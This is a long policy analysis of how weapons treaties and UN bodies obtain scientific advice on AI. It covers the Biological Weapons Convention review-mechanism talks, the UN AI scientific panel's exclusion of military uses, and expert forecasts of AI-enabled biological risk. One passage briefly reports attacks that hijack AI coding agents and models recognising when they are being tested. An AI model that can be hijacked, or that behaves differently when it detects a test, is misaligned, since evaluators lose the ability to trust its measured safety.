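In 2022, the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention decided to develop a mechanism for reviewing science. They gave the task to a working group open to all members, which also had to cover verification, aid and several other subjects in 60 working days over four years. Outside scientists supported the idea. The International Science Council (2025), for example, called for a dedicated body to assess new science systematically.

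The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) describes a two-layer design. Every member state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of the chosen topics. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then study the same topics over two three-day meetings and write a report with findings and recommendations. States could add temporary working groups of up to 15 people for questions that need more depth. Three new full-time staff would support this work.

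The two layers are a compromise. A technical discussion with an expert from each of well over 180 member countries would be too large to be useful, but small countries do not want to get their scientific advice from a group of only 25. The chemical weapons treaty works with just the small group, though its members have had a quarter of a century to get used to it.

Suppose a laboratory publishes an alarming result on AI and viruses in January. Under the draft's calendar, if states had already chosen a topic that covers it, the Review Group could take it up by March and the Reporting Committee later in the year, and governments would have a report at their annual meeting in December, after about 11 months. Otherwise, states might first have to assign the topic at that December meeting and would get the report a year later, after about 23 months. A temporary working group could be quicker,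 but a single objection could stop states from creating one, because they would use a "silence procedure", under which a proposal passes only if nobody objects. So even a working mechanism might need about as long for a new topic as the OPCW needed for AI.

### Whose experts?

Everyone in the negotiations agrees that the experts should act as individuals, but they disagree about what follows from that. At a meeting on 18 August 2026, delegates debated a single sentence asking committee members to submit a statement of any conflict of interest. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* is an automatic transcript with obvious errors, so its exact wording may be unreliable, but the delegates' positions are clear enough.

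Russia saw no need for the sentence on conflict-of-interest declarations. Its delegate argued that a state takes responsibility for the person it nominates, and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. Cuba said nobody could verify the declarations. The Brazilian chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer, repeatedly raised the question of punishment, asking whether the scientist or the government that sent them would be to blame if the scientist hid shares in a biotechnology company. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, replied that such declarations are routine in science and are not meant to punish anyone. The United States added that people with relevant experience often have conflicts of interest, and that governments can weigh advice better when they know where it comes from.

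The best evidence in this exchange came from the chemical treaty. Panama cited the OPCW Board's rule that a member with a conflict of interest must step back from the activity concerned or stop taking part. Poland said that members are also invited under the Board's rules to report a colleague's possible conflict, and that it had never seen a state abuse those rules. But India thought experience under the same treaty had raised worries about politicisation, and proposed making the statement voluntary. Poland's recollection is weak evidence because it comes from one country, but it is based on how an existing rule had worked over many years, whereas Russia described what might go wrong.

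Even a strict rule on declaring interests would solve only part of the problem. Richard Guthrie, who reports on these talks from Geneva, observes in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that scientists take such declarations seriously because they can lose future roles and funding over a false one. This is true of a university professor, but a scientist in a government laboratory may have more to fear from contradicting the government, and a form covering shares and consultancies will not reveal that pressure. The OPCW faces the same difficulty, but its Director-General can choose among the nominees.

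### Choosing and replacing them

The biological treaty has no equivalent official, so its members would have to choose the committee together. In February 2026, delegates favoured letting the mechanism's chair compile a list from the states' nominations, which a Review Conference, held about every five years, would then adopt as a package. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that the chair would have to prepare the list before the conference, but the conference would have to create the mechanism before it could have a chair. A special arrangement for the first round could deal with this. It is less clear what would happen if a conference could not agree on the names. In 2016 a Review Conference failed to agree on a work programme and left the matter to the following year's annual meeting, but some states do not want annual meetings to have such powers.

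Delegations also disagreed about geographical representation and gender balance. Niger wanted the committee to reflect "equitable geographical representation" as an outcome, which earlier wording had treated only as an aim. Many delegations supported this and a reference to gender balance. The United States wanted to delete both and was the only delegation that would not join a consensus. A committee without members from countries that are only now building biotechnology industries may give worse advice because it misjudges who can obtain which technologies, though a strict quota could exclude a specialist the committee needs.

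Delegates disagreed similarly over how to replace a member who leaves early. Some wanted the member's home state to send a successor. Others wanted the mechanism's chair to choose one, because an expert whose seat belongs to a state looks like that state's representative. By August the draft included a reserve list of up to ten experts. On the last day of the August session, delegates accepted text under which states would meet informally to decide on a replacement, which saves the cost of a formal meeting and keeps the choice with governments.

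### What the reports may contain, and who gets them

Some delegates have wanted "substantive" reports from the scientists and others "factual" ones. Nobody defined the terms, but CBW Events takes "substantive" to mean a report with conclusions and recommendations, and "factual" to mean a shorter summary of the discussion, including differing views. A factual version of the OPCW's AI report, for example, would have told governments that laboratories are becoming more automated but left out the advice to draw up indicators, contact the companies that sell synthesis software, and keep monitoring.

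The narrower version is defensible because a recommendation to restrict equipment would affect trade, and countries that import biotechnology have long complained that others refuse to sell to them. They may suspect that scientists from exporting countries would present such refusals as scientifically justified. But the 2025 draft already asks the committee to record different and minority views, so dissenters can object publicly without silencing everyone else. The draft also requires consensus on the whole report, so scientists may drop a warning to get a paragraph agreed, and readers would not know it had been removed.

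States also disagreed about how often the experts should report. Russia argued that the treaty assigns the review of new science to the Review Conference, so the reports should go there. Britain replied that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine their value. Panama compared this with aid projects, which nobody would leave waiting five years for approval. On 19 August a small group of delegates reached a compromise, which the full meeting accepted. The Review Group would report to states every year, and the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years.

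This is a real gain for early warning, because a report on AI every five years would be nearly useless. The trade-off may be that the 25 specialists would not have the final say over their own findings. The CBW Events account suggests that those findings would reach governments through the Review Group, where every state may have a nominee.

States have also kept much of the control over which subjects the advisory body would study. Under the 2025 draft, a Review Conference would choose the broad themes by consensus, so one government could keep a theme it opposed off the list for five years. Some delegations tried to remove the words "by consensus", and in August the chair set the whole question aside so that other work could continue. At the OPCW, by contrast, a single official could decide that a group on AI was needed.

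### How far the negotiations have got

By late August 2026, negotiators had agreed or provisionally agreed about 93.5% of the working group's draft report. In February the figure had risen from roughly 60% to 75% in a week. These percentages count words across the whole text, regardless of subject, and science advice is only one part of it. They are also a poor guide to the chance of success, because states accept each paragraph on the condition that they later accept the complete document. If the document fails, no state has to honour any of it.

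The working group acts by consensus and is negotiating scientific advice as a package with a mechanism for international cooperation and aid. Some delegates insist that the two have equal prominence. A dispute over trade sanctions, or over who may donate to an aid fund, could therefore block the scientists' committee. At the meeting on 18 August, Russia several times withheld approval of text on the science mechanism, including how to appoint its chair, until others approved a paragraph in a different part of the draft. CBW Events names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions to the general direction of the talks, which the vast majority supported. The United States also blocked wording on several points.

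The tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA. Five of the original 60 working days remained. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement the whole process risked "imploding". Even with an agreement in December, creating the mechanism would require a decision by the next Review Conference, in 2027. Meyer has urged states to word their decisions so that the 2027 conference can put them into effect at once, since they might otherwise have to wait for the following conference, in 2032.

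AI still comes up in the treaty's meetings. Meyer opened the August session by mentioning reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and called this a sign of new security challenges. He may well be right, but the delegates had no scientific body of their own to ask how the viruses were made, what they could infect, or how much skill the work had taken. Each delegation had to rely on advisers at home, if it had any. Several delegations in Geneva have only one person most of the time.

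### The Trieste simulation

The negotiators had one trial run to consider. In February 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, to simulate a scientific advisory body for the biological treaty, with AI as the test topic. The group was somewhat larger than the Reporting Committee in the current draft and much smaller than a full Review Group. Choosing AI made the exercise harder and more useful because AI spans many fields, and no single specialist could have covered them all.

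An exercise like this can test practical matters, such as whether scientists from so many countries can agree on an account of a technical subject in the time available, and what expertise they lack. It also gives diplomats a sample of advice to examine while they debate the design. It cannot reproduce the pressures that have held up the negotiations, because no government had to accept the result and conceding a point in Trieste did not commit anyone to conceding it in Geneva. A single meeting also cannot show whether a group would notice a slow change over several years or admit that its previous report was wrong. The Trieste exercise is therefore modest evidence that scientists could do this work, but it did not test whether governments would let them.

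### What the comparison can show

| | Chemical treaty | Biological treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | The Director-General, from states' nominees | A Review Conference, from states' nominees (proposed) |
| Who can open a new subject | The Director-General | Member states, with the role of consensus in dispute (proposed) |
| Report on AI | March 2026, about 20 months after the announcement of the group | None; a first report from the new body could come in about 2028 |
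| Earlier collective work on AI | Board reviews and workshops from 2017 onwards | No permanent body to carry it out |

The chemical treaty was faster. If states create the biological mechanism in 2027, its first full report could arrive about six years after they decided to develop it. Most of that time goes to negotiating the body. The draft's calendar suggests that the mechanism might later work at a pace similar to the OPCW's. A government that wants timely advice on AI would do well to have a body in place before a crisis, even a slow one, because creating the body takes longer than producing any report.

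The chemical board also had better access to the people it needed. Its AI group could question the inspectors who would use its advice and invite chemists and software developers from several continents. The biological treaty's support unit can organise expert panels, but it has no standing group of scientists to question the speakers and record the group's joint conclusions. Neither arrangement gives scientists a right to examine an AI company's unreleased models or a state's secret laboratories, so a treaty board has to rely on what others choose to disclose about them.

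Continuity may be the most underrated difference. The OPCW's Board could look back at its own reviews from 2012, 2018 and 2023. The diplomats in Geneva who work on the Biological Weapons Convention change posts every few years and take their knowledge with them. Before the 2022 conference, various organisations taught delegates how scientific advice works. CBW Events estimates that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those delegates were still taking part, so the training has to start again with each new group. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes a recent round of dialogues on scientific advice and practical tools convened by the UN's disarmament research institute.

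Nobody can tell from these two cases whether scientific advice has prevented any harm. More armies have wanted chemical weapons than biological ones, because chemical weapons are easier to make and aim and their effects are more predictable. Russia has used a choking agent in Ukraine although the chemical treaty has a scientific board, while biological weapons have not become widespread in half a century under a treaty without one, but that difference is poor evidence against the board. The chemical treaty also has inspectors, laboratories and a much larger budget, any of which could matter more than the advice. To detect a board's effect, an investigator would have to find a decision that a government took because of the board and work out what would have happened otherwise. The AI report is too recent for that, but an investigator could start with the older reviews and ask which recommendations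 the OPCW carried out and whether inspectors found anything as a result.

Lewis argued in August 2026 that treaty talks cannot manage AI-related biological risk, and the record in Geneva gives this view considerable support. In 55 working days over four years, negotiators have not yet created even a purely advisory committee, while the technology it would advise on has changed several times. Limits on AI models or on the sale of synthetic DNA would be harder to agree on because they would cost somebody money. Some delegates have privately begun to ask whether another forum would do better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and could cover scientific advice for investigations of alleged use.

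A committee's advice could still be useful, despite the failure to agree on creating one. National governments and companies will have to do most of the work of managing the risks, through safeguards on models, checks on DNA orders and ordinary police work. They could use a shared account of what is technically possible, particularly the many governments without their own AI testing institute. The chemical weapons board shows that a treaty body can produce such an account despite political divisions, though it works too slowly to be a good source of urgent warnings.

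## International AI panels and the exclusion of military uses

Each treaty board deals with one class of weapon. Two newer international reviews, the International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel that began work in February 2026, cover AI in general. But the General Assembly has barred the UN panel from studying military AI, and the diplomats who discuss military AI have no scientific panel to advise them.

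### The UN panel

UN member states agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. They settled its terms in August 2025 in resolution 79/325, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can come from the same country or employer. They publish one report a year, which should be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do, and they can add thematic briefs when they see a need.

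Their job is to synthesise existing research. The resolution gives them no right to test a model or see a company's internal results. It also gives them no budget, so they depend on existing UN staff and voluntary donations.

Candidates for the AI panel must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Negotiators went from encouraging disclosure to requiring it between two drafts 20 days apart. A year later, delegates to the biological weapons talks were still arguing over whether to ask for any such disclosure. One likely reason the AI negotiators moved faster is that the General Assembly can vote, so a single objector has little leverage.

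The United States did not force a vote on the resolution in August 2025, but in September, as SIPRI recounts, it rejected the panel's companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, arguing that central control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Russia and China voted in favour. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*.

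Two Americans sit on the panel despite the US vote. The vote matters more for the panel's access to information, because American companies build many of the leading models and their government has given them no reason to share anything with the UN.

### How the military limit entered the text

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and published a first draft on 19 March 2025, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). By 4 June they had reached a second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). In that revision, the words "non-military domain" describe only the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that gave rise to the panel. Nothing in the text barred the panel from examining military uses, though a delegate could have argued that its civilian origins implied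 a civilian remit.

The next United Nations draft, of 24 June, states that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and does not touch on military development or use. By 17 July the negotiators had extended this limit, in the fourth revision, to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that version. The second change was probably more important, because a resolution that only focused on non-military AI would have left the scientists some room to choose their subjects.

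It is not publicly clear which states wanted the military exclusion, because the drafts do not name the governments that proposed each change. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the clause among the June additions without attributing it to anyone. When the Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August, Iraq spoke for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, and Denmark spoke for the European Union. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, does not record either of them mentioning the exclusion.

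Russia and the United States are the obvious suspects for having requested the clause excluding military uses in June 2025, but the evidence comes from later votes and cannot show who did. Both countries voted against a resolution on military AI in December 2025. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The draft supports the work of the scientific panel (RAPSI, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026) and leaves out military uses (Kommersant, *Зампостпреда при ООН*, 2026). Russia therefore seems content with UN science on AI as long as it stays civilian.

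A more innocent explanation is that some states may have wanted the 2025 clause simply to match the UN's existing separation of military and civilian AI. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a resolution from December 2024, explicitly does not cover civilian AI. Its sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, want the UN to discuss military AI, so they were not separating the two subjects to avoid that discussion.

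### What the July 2026 report covers

The members had less than five months to produce their first report, which they call preliminary. Their co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, described the work to the Assembly in June. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, the members split into seven working groups, met online every week and gathered once in person, in Madrid in April. Ressa told delegates that because 40 people had to agree, they would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report's warnings can therefore be read as the ones nobody on the panel was prepared to block, and a threat that worried only ten members might not appear at all.

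One of the seven working groups of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers both security and the environment, in about three pages. The panel's most detailed passage concerns models that find software flaws, above all Anthropic's Mythos. Within a few weeks of testing, a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

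This is good evidence of capability, but the panel gathered it second-hand. It cites Anthropic on the programme that gave selected organisations access to the model, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, on Mozilla's own results. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, although its own figures give an increase of at least 1,300%. The error is harmless, but it suggests that the members had to work quickly. They do not estimate when attackers will have equally good tools, which is what a government would most want to know. The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

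On chemical and biological weapons, the members write that AI is lowering the expertise someone needs to develop and use engineered agents, but that they cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the size of this risk. They consider only misuse by non-state actors, and explain that chemical and biological misuse in the military domain falls outside their mandate. The panel can therefore assess whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help a state's weapons programme, although much of the technical evidence would be the same.

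The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans thematic briefs on pressing issues as they arise. Its published examples include the environment, child safety, space, quantum technology and financial markets. They do not include cyberattacks or biological misuse, though the list is open-ended and the resolution does not prevent a brief on how criminals use AI. This looks like a missed opportunity, because a short brief on cyber misuse every few months would be more useful to the many governments without a testing institute than a few pages once a year.

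### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which is older and narrower than the panel. Roughly 100 independent experts contribute to each edition. Some 30 governments, along with bodies including the EU and the UN, nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The British government published the first edition in January 2025, and its AI institute provides the secretariat. SIPRI compares the project to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Unlike Bengio's writers, however, climate scientists have to agree their summary line by line with governments.

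Their independence has not always brought them an audience. The Paris AI summit of February 2025 was the first since the report was completed, and its organisers had shifted the agenda from safety to the benefits of AI. They did not invite Bengio to present the findings in the official programme, so he discussed them at side events.

The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. It treats cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as misuse risks, and its mandate does not exclude military uses. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues find that criminals and state-linked attackers already use these models in cyber operations, but they leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice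 build a chemical or biological weapon. This is evidence that the companies were worried and uncertain, but it does not show that a novice could succeed. The report contains little on drones with specialised targeting software, because they are not general-purpose AI.

Bengio's team found that the field moved too quickly for a yearly report, so they began issuing shorter updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities, and the second, in November, covered safeguards. But an update depends on the research that has appeared in the meantime, and the team does not grade threats on a fixed scale that would show whether a threat had grown since the last edition.

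The two reviews are less independent than they look. They share a chair, and the UN panel cites the safety report many times, including on the evidence dilemma. When both reach the same conclusion about cyber risk, a government should not count this as two separate confirmations.

### Who looks at military AI

Four international processes deal with AI in weapons and military decisions. None has the production of regular scientific assessments as its main task.

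| Process | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| UN exchanges of June 2026 | States, with outside experts and observers | Diplomatic positions |
| UNIDIR forum, announced October 2026 | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society | Not yet clear; a related project will write voluntary guidelines |
| GC REAIM, report of September 2025 | An independent commission | Recommendations |
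| Autonomous weapons talks, extended in November 2026 | States that have joined a weapons convention | Diplomatic positions and draft rules |

The exchanges took place in Geneva on 15–17 June under resolution 80/58, which the Assembly had adopted the previous December by 167 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the earlier committee vote, in which the United States and Russia opposed both this resolution and a second one on the military use of AI. The exchanges started from a report by the Secretary-General, António Guterres, that summarised 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. In their submissions, governments listed greater precision and a lower chance of error than humans among the advantages of military AI. Someone could test these claims, at least for a particular system and task, but nobody in the process was responsible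 for doing so.

Some of the experts who addressed delegates discussed the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States stayed away and that Russia firmly opposed any binding measures. Participants considered options ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges, but agreed only that more consultations would be useful. The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists "What is the 'military domain'?" as the first question in the session on terminology. The Assembly had by then been using the phrase for ten months to limit what its scientists could study.

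UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is better able to produce evidence because it employs researchers. In summer 2026 it opened a centre on AI, peace and security with funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five major nuclear powers. In October UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced a forum on military AI within the centre. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) found him vague about what the forum would do. He was clearer about two parallel projects, one to write voluntary guidelines for companies and one on armed groups' misuse of AI. The funding is encouraging, since two of the five countries had voted against even discussing military AI under resolution 80/58. The money could also make the institute reluctant to publish findings that embarrass a donor.

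The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) was an initiative of a 2023 summit, part of a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The summit asked the commission for short-term and long-term recommendations. South Korea launched the resulting report, *Responsible by Design*, at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, where the audience was prominent but no one was obliged to respond. The commission's mandate was for a single guidance report, so governments will need other sources to learn how military AI has changed since then.

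The autonomous weapons talks, the oldest of the four, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. A "group of governmental experts" has led them since 2017, but despite its name it is mostly a place for governments to negotiate. In 2025 delegates spent much of their time debating how to describe the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most others feared that it would exempt systems that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, partly because they feared that a looser one would include guided missiles. SIPRI concludes that these seemingly technical disputes reflect states' interests in how much a future agreement would cover. A scientific panel could have told the delegates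 which existing weapons each wording would include, but the delegates would still have had to decide which ones to restrict.

The group's mandate ran out in 2026. On 21 November, after a week of talks, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. According to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker result. Decisions need consensus, so any one government can block them. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who also chairs the biological weapons talks.

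### Why leave the military out?

Secrecy is a serious practical reason for excluding military uses. The panel summarises published research, and armies publish little about how their AI performs. To judge whether a targeting system confuses ambulances with troop carriers, a scientist would need the army's test data and strike records. Without them, the panel would have to rely on manufacturers' brochures, leaks and press reports, and its conclusions about military AI would be much weaker than those about jobs or languages.

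The UN also has a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, so UN scientific panels are not automatically barred from military subjects. But scientists can estimate much of what a nuclear war would do to cities, the climate and harvests without knowing the details of anyone's warheads. An assessment of military AI would largely have to examine the details of the system.

Governments also regard defence as a national matter. A state that would let foreign scientists comment on chatbots in its schools may not want them to comment on its drones, especially if the findings could help an enemy or strengthen the case for a treaty it opposes. These concerns explain why states resist scrutiny, but they are a poor reason to exempt them from it, since the chemical weapons treaty has had both inspectors and a scientific board for decades.

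The best argument for excluding military uses is that the panel might not exist otherwise. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. Its December 2025 resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI passed by large majorities, but Russia and the United States voted against both. If the panel's mandate had included weapons, Russia would probably have fought it and China might have hesitated, though nobody can be sure because the Assembly never voted on a version without the exclusion. The exclusion did not secure lasting American support, since the United States voted against the panel's members six months after resolution 79/325 was adopted.

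Excluding military uses may also have helped the scientists work together. The panel has members from Iran, Israel and the United States, and it drafted its report in the months when American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran with the help of Maven, an AI targeting system. Ressa told the Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. Those differences might have been harder to overcome if a working group had needed to agree on three pages about Maven.

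### One model, two uses

The exclusion of military uses depends on who uses AI, but most of the evidence is about what a model can do. A model that can find a flaw in OpenBSD can find it for a software company, a ransomware gang or a military cyber unit. The panel can describe the flaw and how the gang might use it, but not how the military unit might. The unit is likely to have more money, more skilled staff and better access to the strongest models than the gang, so the panel may have to leave out the most capable attackers.

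The panel may not study military uses of AI, and the UN's resolutions on military AI do not cover civilian AI. An army's use of a commercial model adapted for planning strikes could therefore be left out of both. The organisers of the June exchanges seem to have noticed this gap, because they devoted one of the 13 sessions to AI and other technologies, and asked how civilian models might affect cybersecurity and what could be learned from the biological and chemical treaties. But the session was a 90-minute discussion among delegates, with no scientists to study the questions afterwards and report on them.

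Governments are giving up the separation between civilian and military AI. The European Union used to keep its civilian AI policy apart from defence, but in October 2025, as SIPRI notes, the European Commission made defence one of 11 priority sectors in its strategy for spreading the use of AI. An assessment that covers only civilian uses becomes harder to justify if the same public programme and computers serve both hospitals and command centres.

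The panel can still do much that is relevant to armies without mentioning them. Its July report describes attacks that hijack AI coding agents, with success rates as high as 84%, and models' growing ability to recognise when they are being tested. A defence ministry that buys a system built on such a model may well inherit both problems. It can read about them in this civilian report, but will not learn there how the system behaves when an enemy jams its sensors, or how often tired officers approve bad recommendations.

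Member states could change the limit when they review the Global Digital Compact, in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. But the UN General Assembly resolution also allows them to decide at that review whether the panel's terms should continue at all, so trying to add military AI could put the civilian work at risk. It would be safer to apply the existing mandate fully to cyber and biological misuse by criminals and terrorists, and to give the military talks in Geneva their own small scientific group.

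## Expert judgement: how well warnings have matched events

The treaty boards and AI panels work mostly from expert opinion. The OPCW's AI group heard 26 presentations and recorded its conclusions, and the UN panel published the points on which its 40 members could agree. Before a government spends money on the basis of such conclusions, it needs to know how often experts have been right and in which direction they tend to err.

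### Turning opinion into an assessment

Experts doing a horizon scan draw on research papers, company announcements and their own contacts, then cut their list to the few developments that seem most important. *Risky Business*, a scan of AI and biology from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, identifies four trends. One is that developers are connecting language models to biological research tools. Another is laboratory automation, which "may" allow research without humans in the loop within a decade. Events could hardly prove that forecast wrong, because "may" also allows for the possibility that it won't happen.

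To calculate a scan's hit rate, someone has to go back to it years later and count how many of the listed items came to matter. They also have to count the important developments it missed. Both counts are needed because a scan can avoid misses by listing everything. The OPCW's Board included AI in its 2018 review, and AI turned out to matter for chemistry. That is one hit, but a hit rate would require checking everything else the Board listed that year.

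In a Delphi exercise, organisers question each expert separately, show the whole group the anonymous answers and the reasons behind them, and then ask again, usually two or three times. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior scientist to disagree with a famous one. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a related design from 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit research group, took 169 forecasters through four stages of deliberation over four months. Answers usually move closer together over the rounds, perhaps because people learn from each other or perhaps only because they dislike being the outlier.

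Open discussion can work too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm with an interest in the result, but the finding suggests that an advisory body should let its members argue before they settle on an estimate.

Scenarios are stories about how a threat could unfold. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) includes a fictional police report in which a cleaning robot enters a ministry's car park at night, follows the ministry's own robots indoors and cleans alongside them. When it recognises the finance minister, it approaches and explodes. The buyer would be hard to trace because, in the story, shops in the Berlin area sell several hundred robots of that make every week. The scenario could prompt a security officer to check whether the building counts its robots, but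 nobody can judge it right or wrong because it gives no date or probability.

Some researchers try to estimate probabilities and costs after scenarios have been written. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts tend to infer future risks only from past ones, so many possible catastrophes are never assigned a probability. It proposes one process for inventing and refining scenarios and another for estimating how likely and how costly each would be. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Setting a price forces people to state their assumptions, but the price can still be badly wrong, and nobody will find out unless an attack happens.

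### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast can be scored if it names an event and a deadline. The usual measure is the Brier score, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who gave it a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, while someone who gave it 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A person who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so an expert whose average is worse than that would have done better by doing the same. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If they believe that something has a 30% chance, they can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by saying 10%.

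One forecast proves little about a forecaster's accuracy, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Over many forecasts, about one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rated at 20% should occur. Cyber forecasters can make enough forecasts to check this in a year or two. For rare catastrophes, scoring forecasts against outcomes is almost useless. If one expert puts the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, both score close to zero after a year without one.

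Many official and academic assessments use words instead of numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more wars among smaller powers are "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It rates several pathways separately, with a level of confidence for each, which is more careful than most such work. But one reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%. Even an exact percentage would not make this forecast much easier to check, because expected harm is an average over possible outcomes and nobody can observe it. The forecast would have to be about something countable, such as attempted attacks.

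### A virology forecast that was years late

The largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The researchers asked participants for the numerical probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI could do particular things.

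The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, as measured by a written test. This was one of several capabilities that the experts linked to an increase of about that size. Most participants did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. FRI and the testing group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025, at least five years earlier than forecast.

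A later FRI survey gives governments a reason to doubt that the real risk is now 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey began after August 2025, when AI had already matched the virologists. Its 77 participants gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, even though their question covered more events, including outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. Most of them may not have heard about the test result, or they may have decided, once the result was real, that doing well on a written test mattered less than the first panel had thought. Nobody can say which, because the panels were different.

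The median also obscures wide disagreement among the forecasters. A quarter of the 77 put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. If the harm in the earlier worked model is raised from $100 billion to $1 trillion, assessment before harm breaks even at a yearly chance of about 0.08%. The median forecast is well above that, but at least a quarter of the forecasters were far below it. Part of the risk comes from laboratory accidents, which a warning about terrorists would not prevent.

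The first panel may be more useful for comparing policies. Its median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two measures were also in place. Companies would keep their models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass safeguards, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Experts who are wrong about the absolute risk could still be right that these measures would remove most of the increase. But nobody will be able to score most of these conditional forecasts, because only one set of conditions will occur in 2028.

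### Progress on tests

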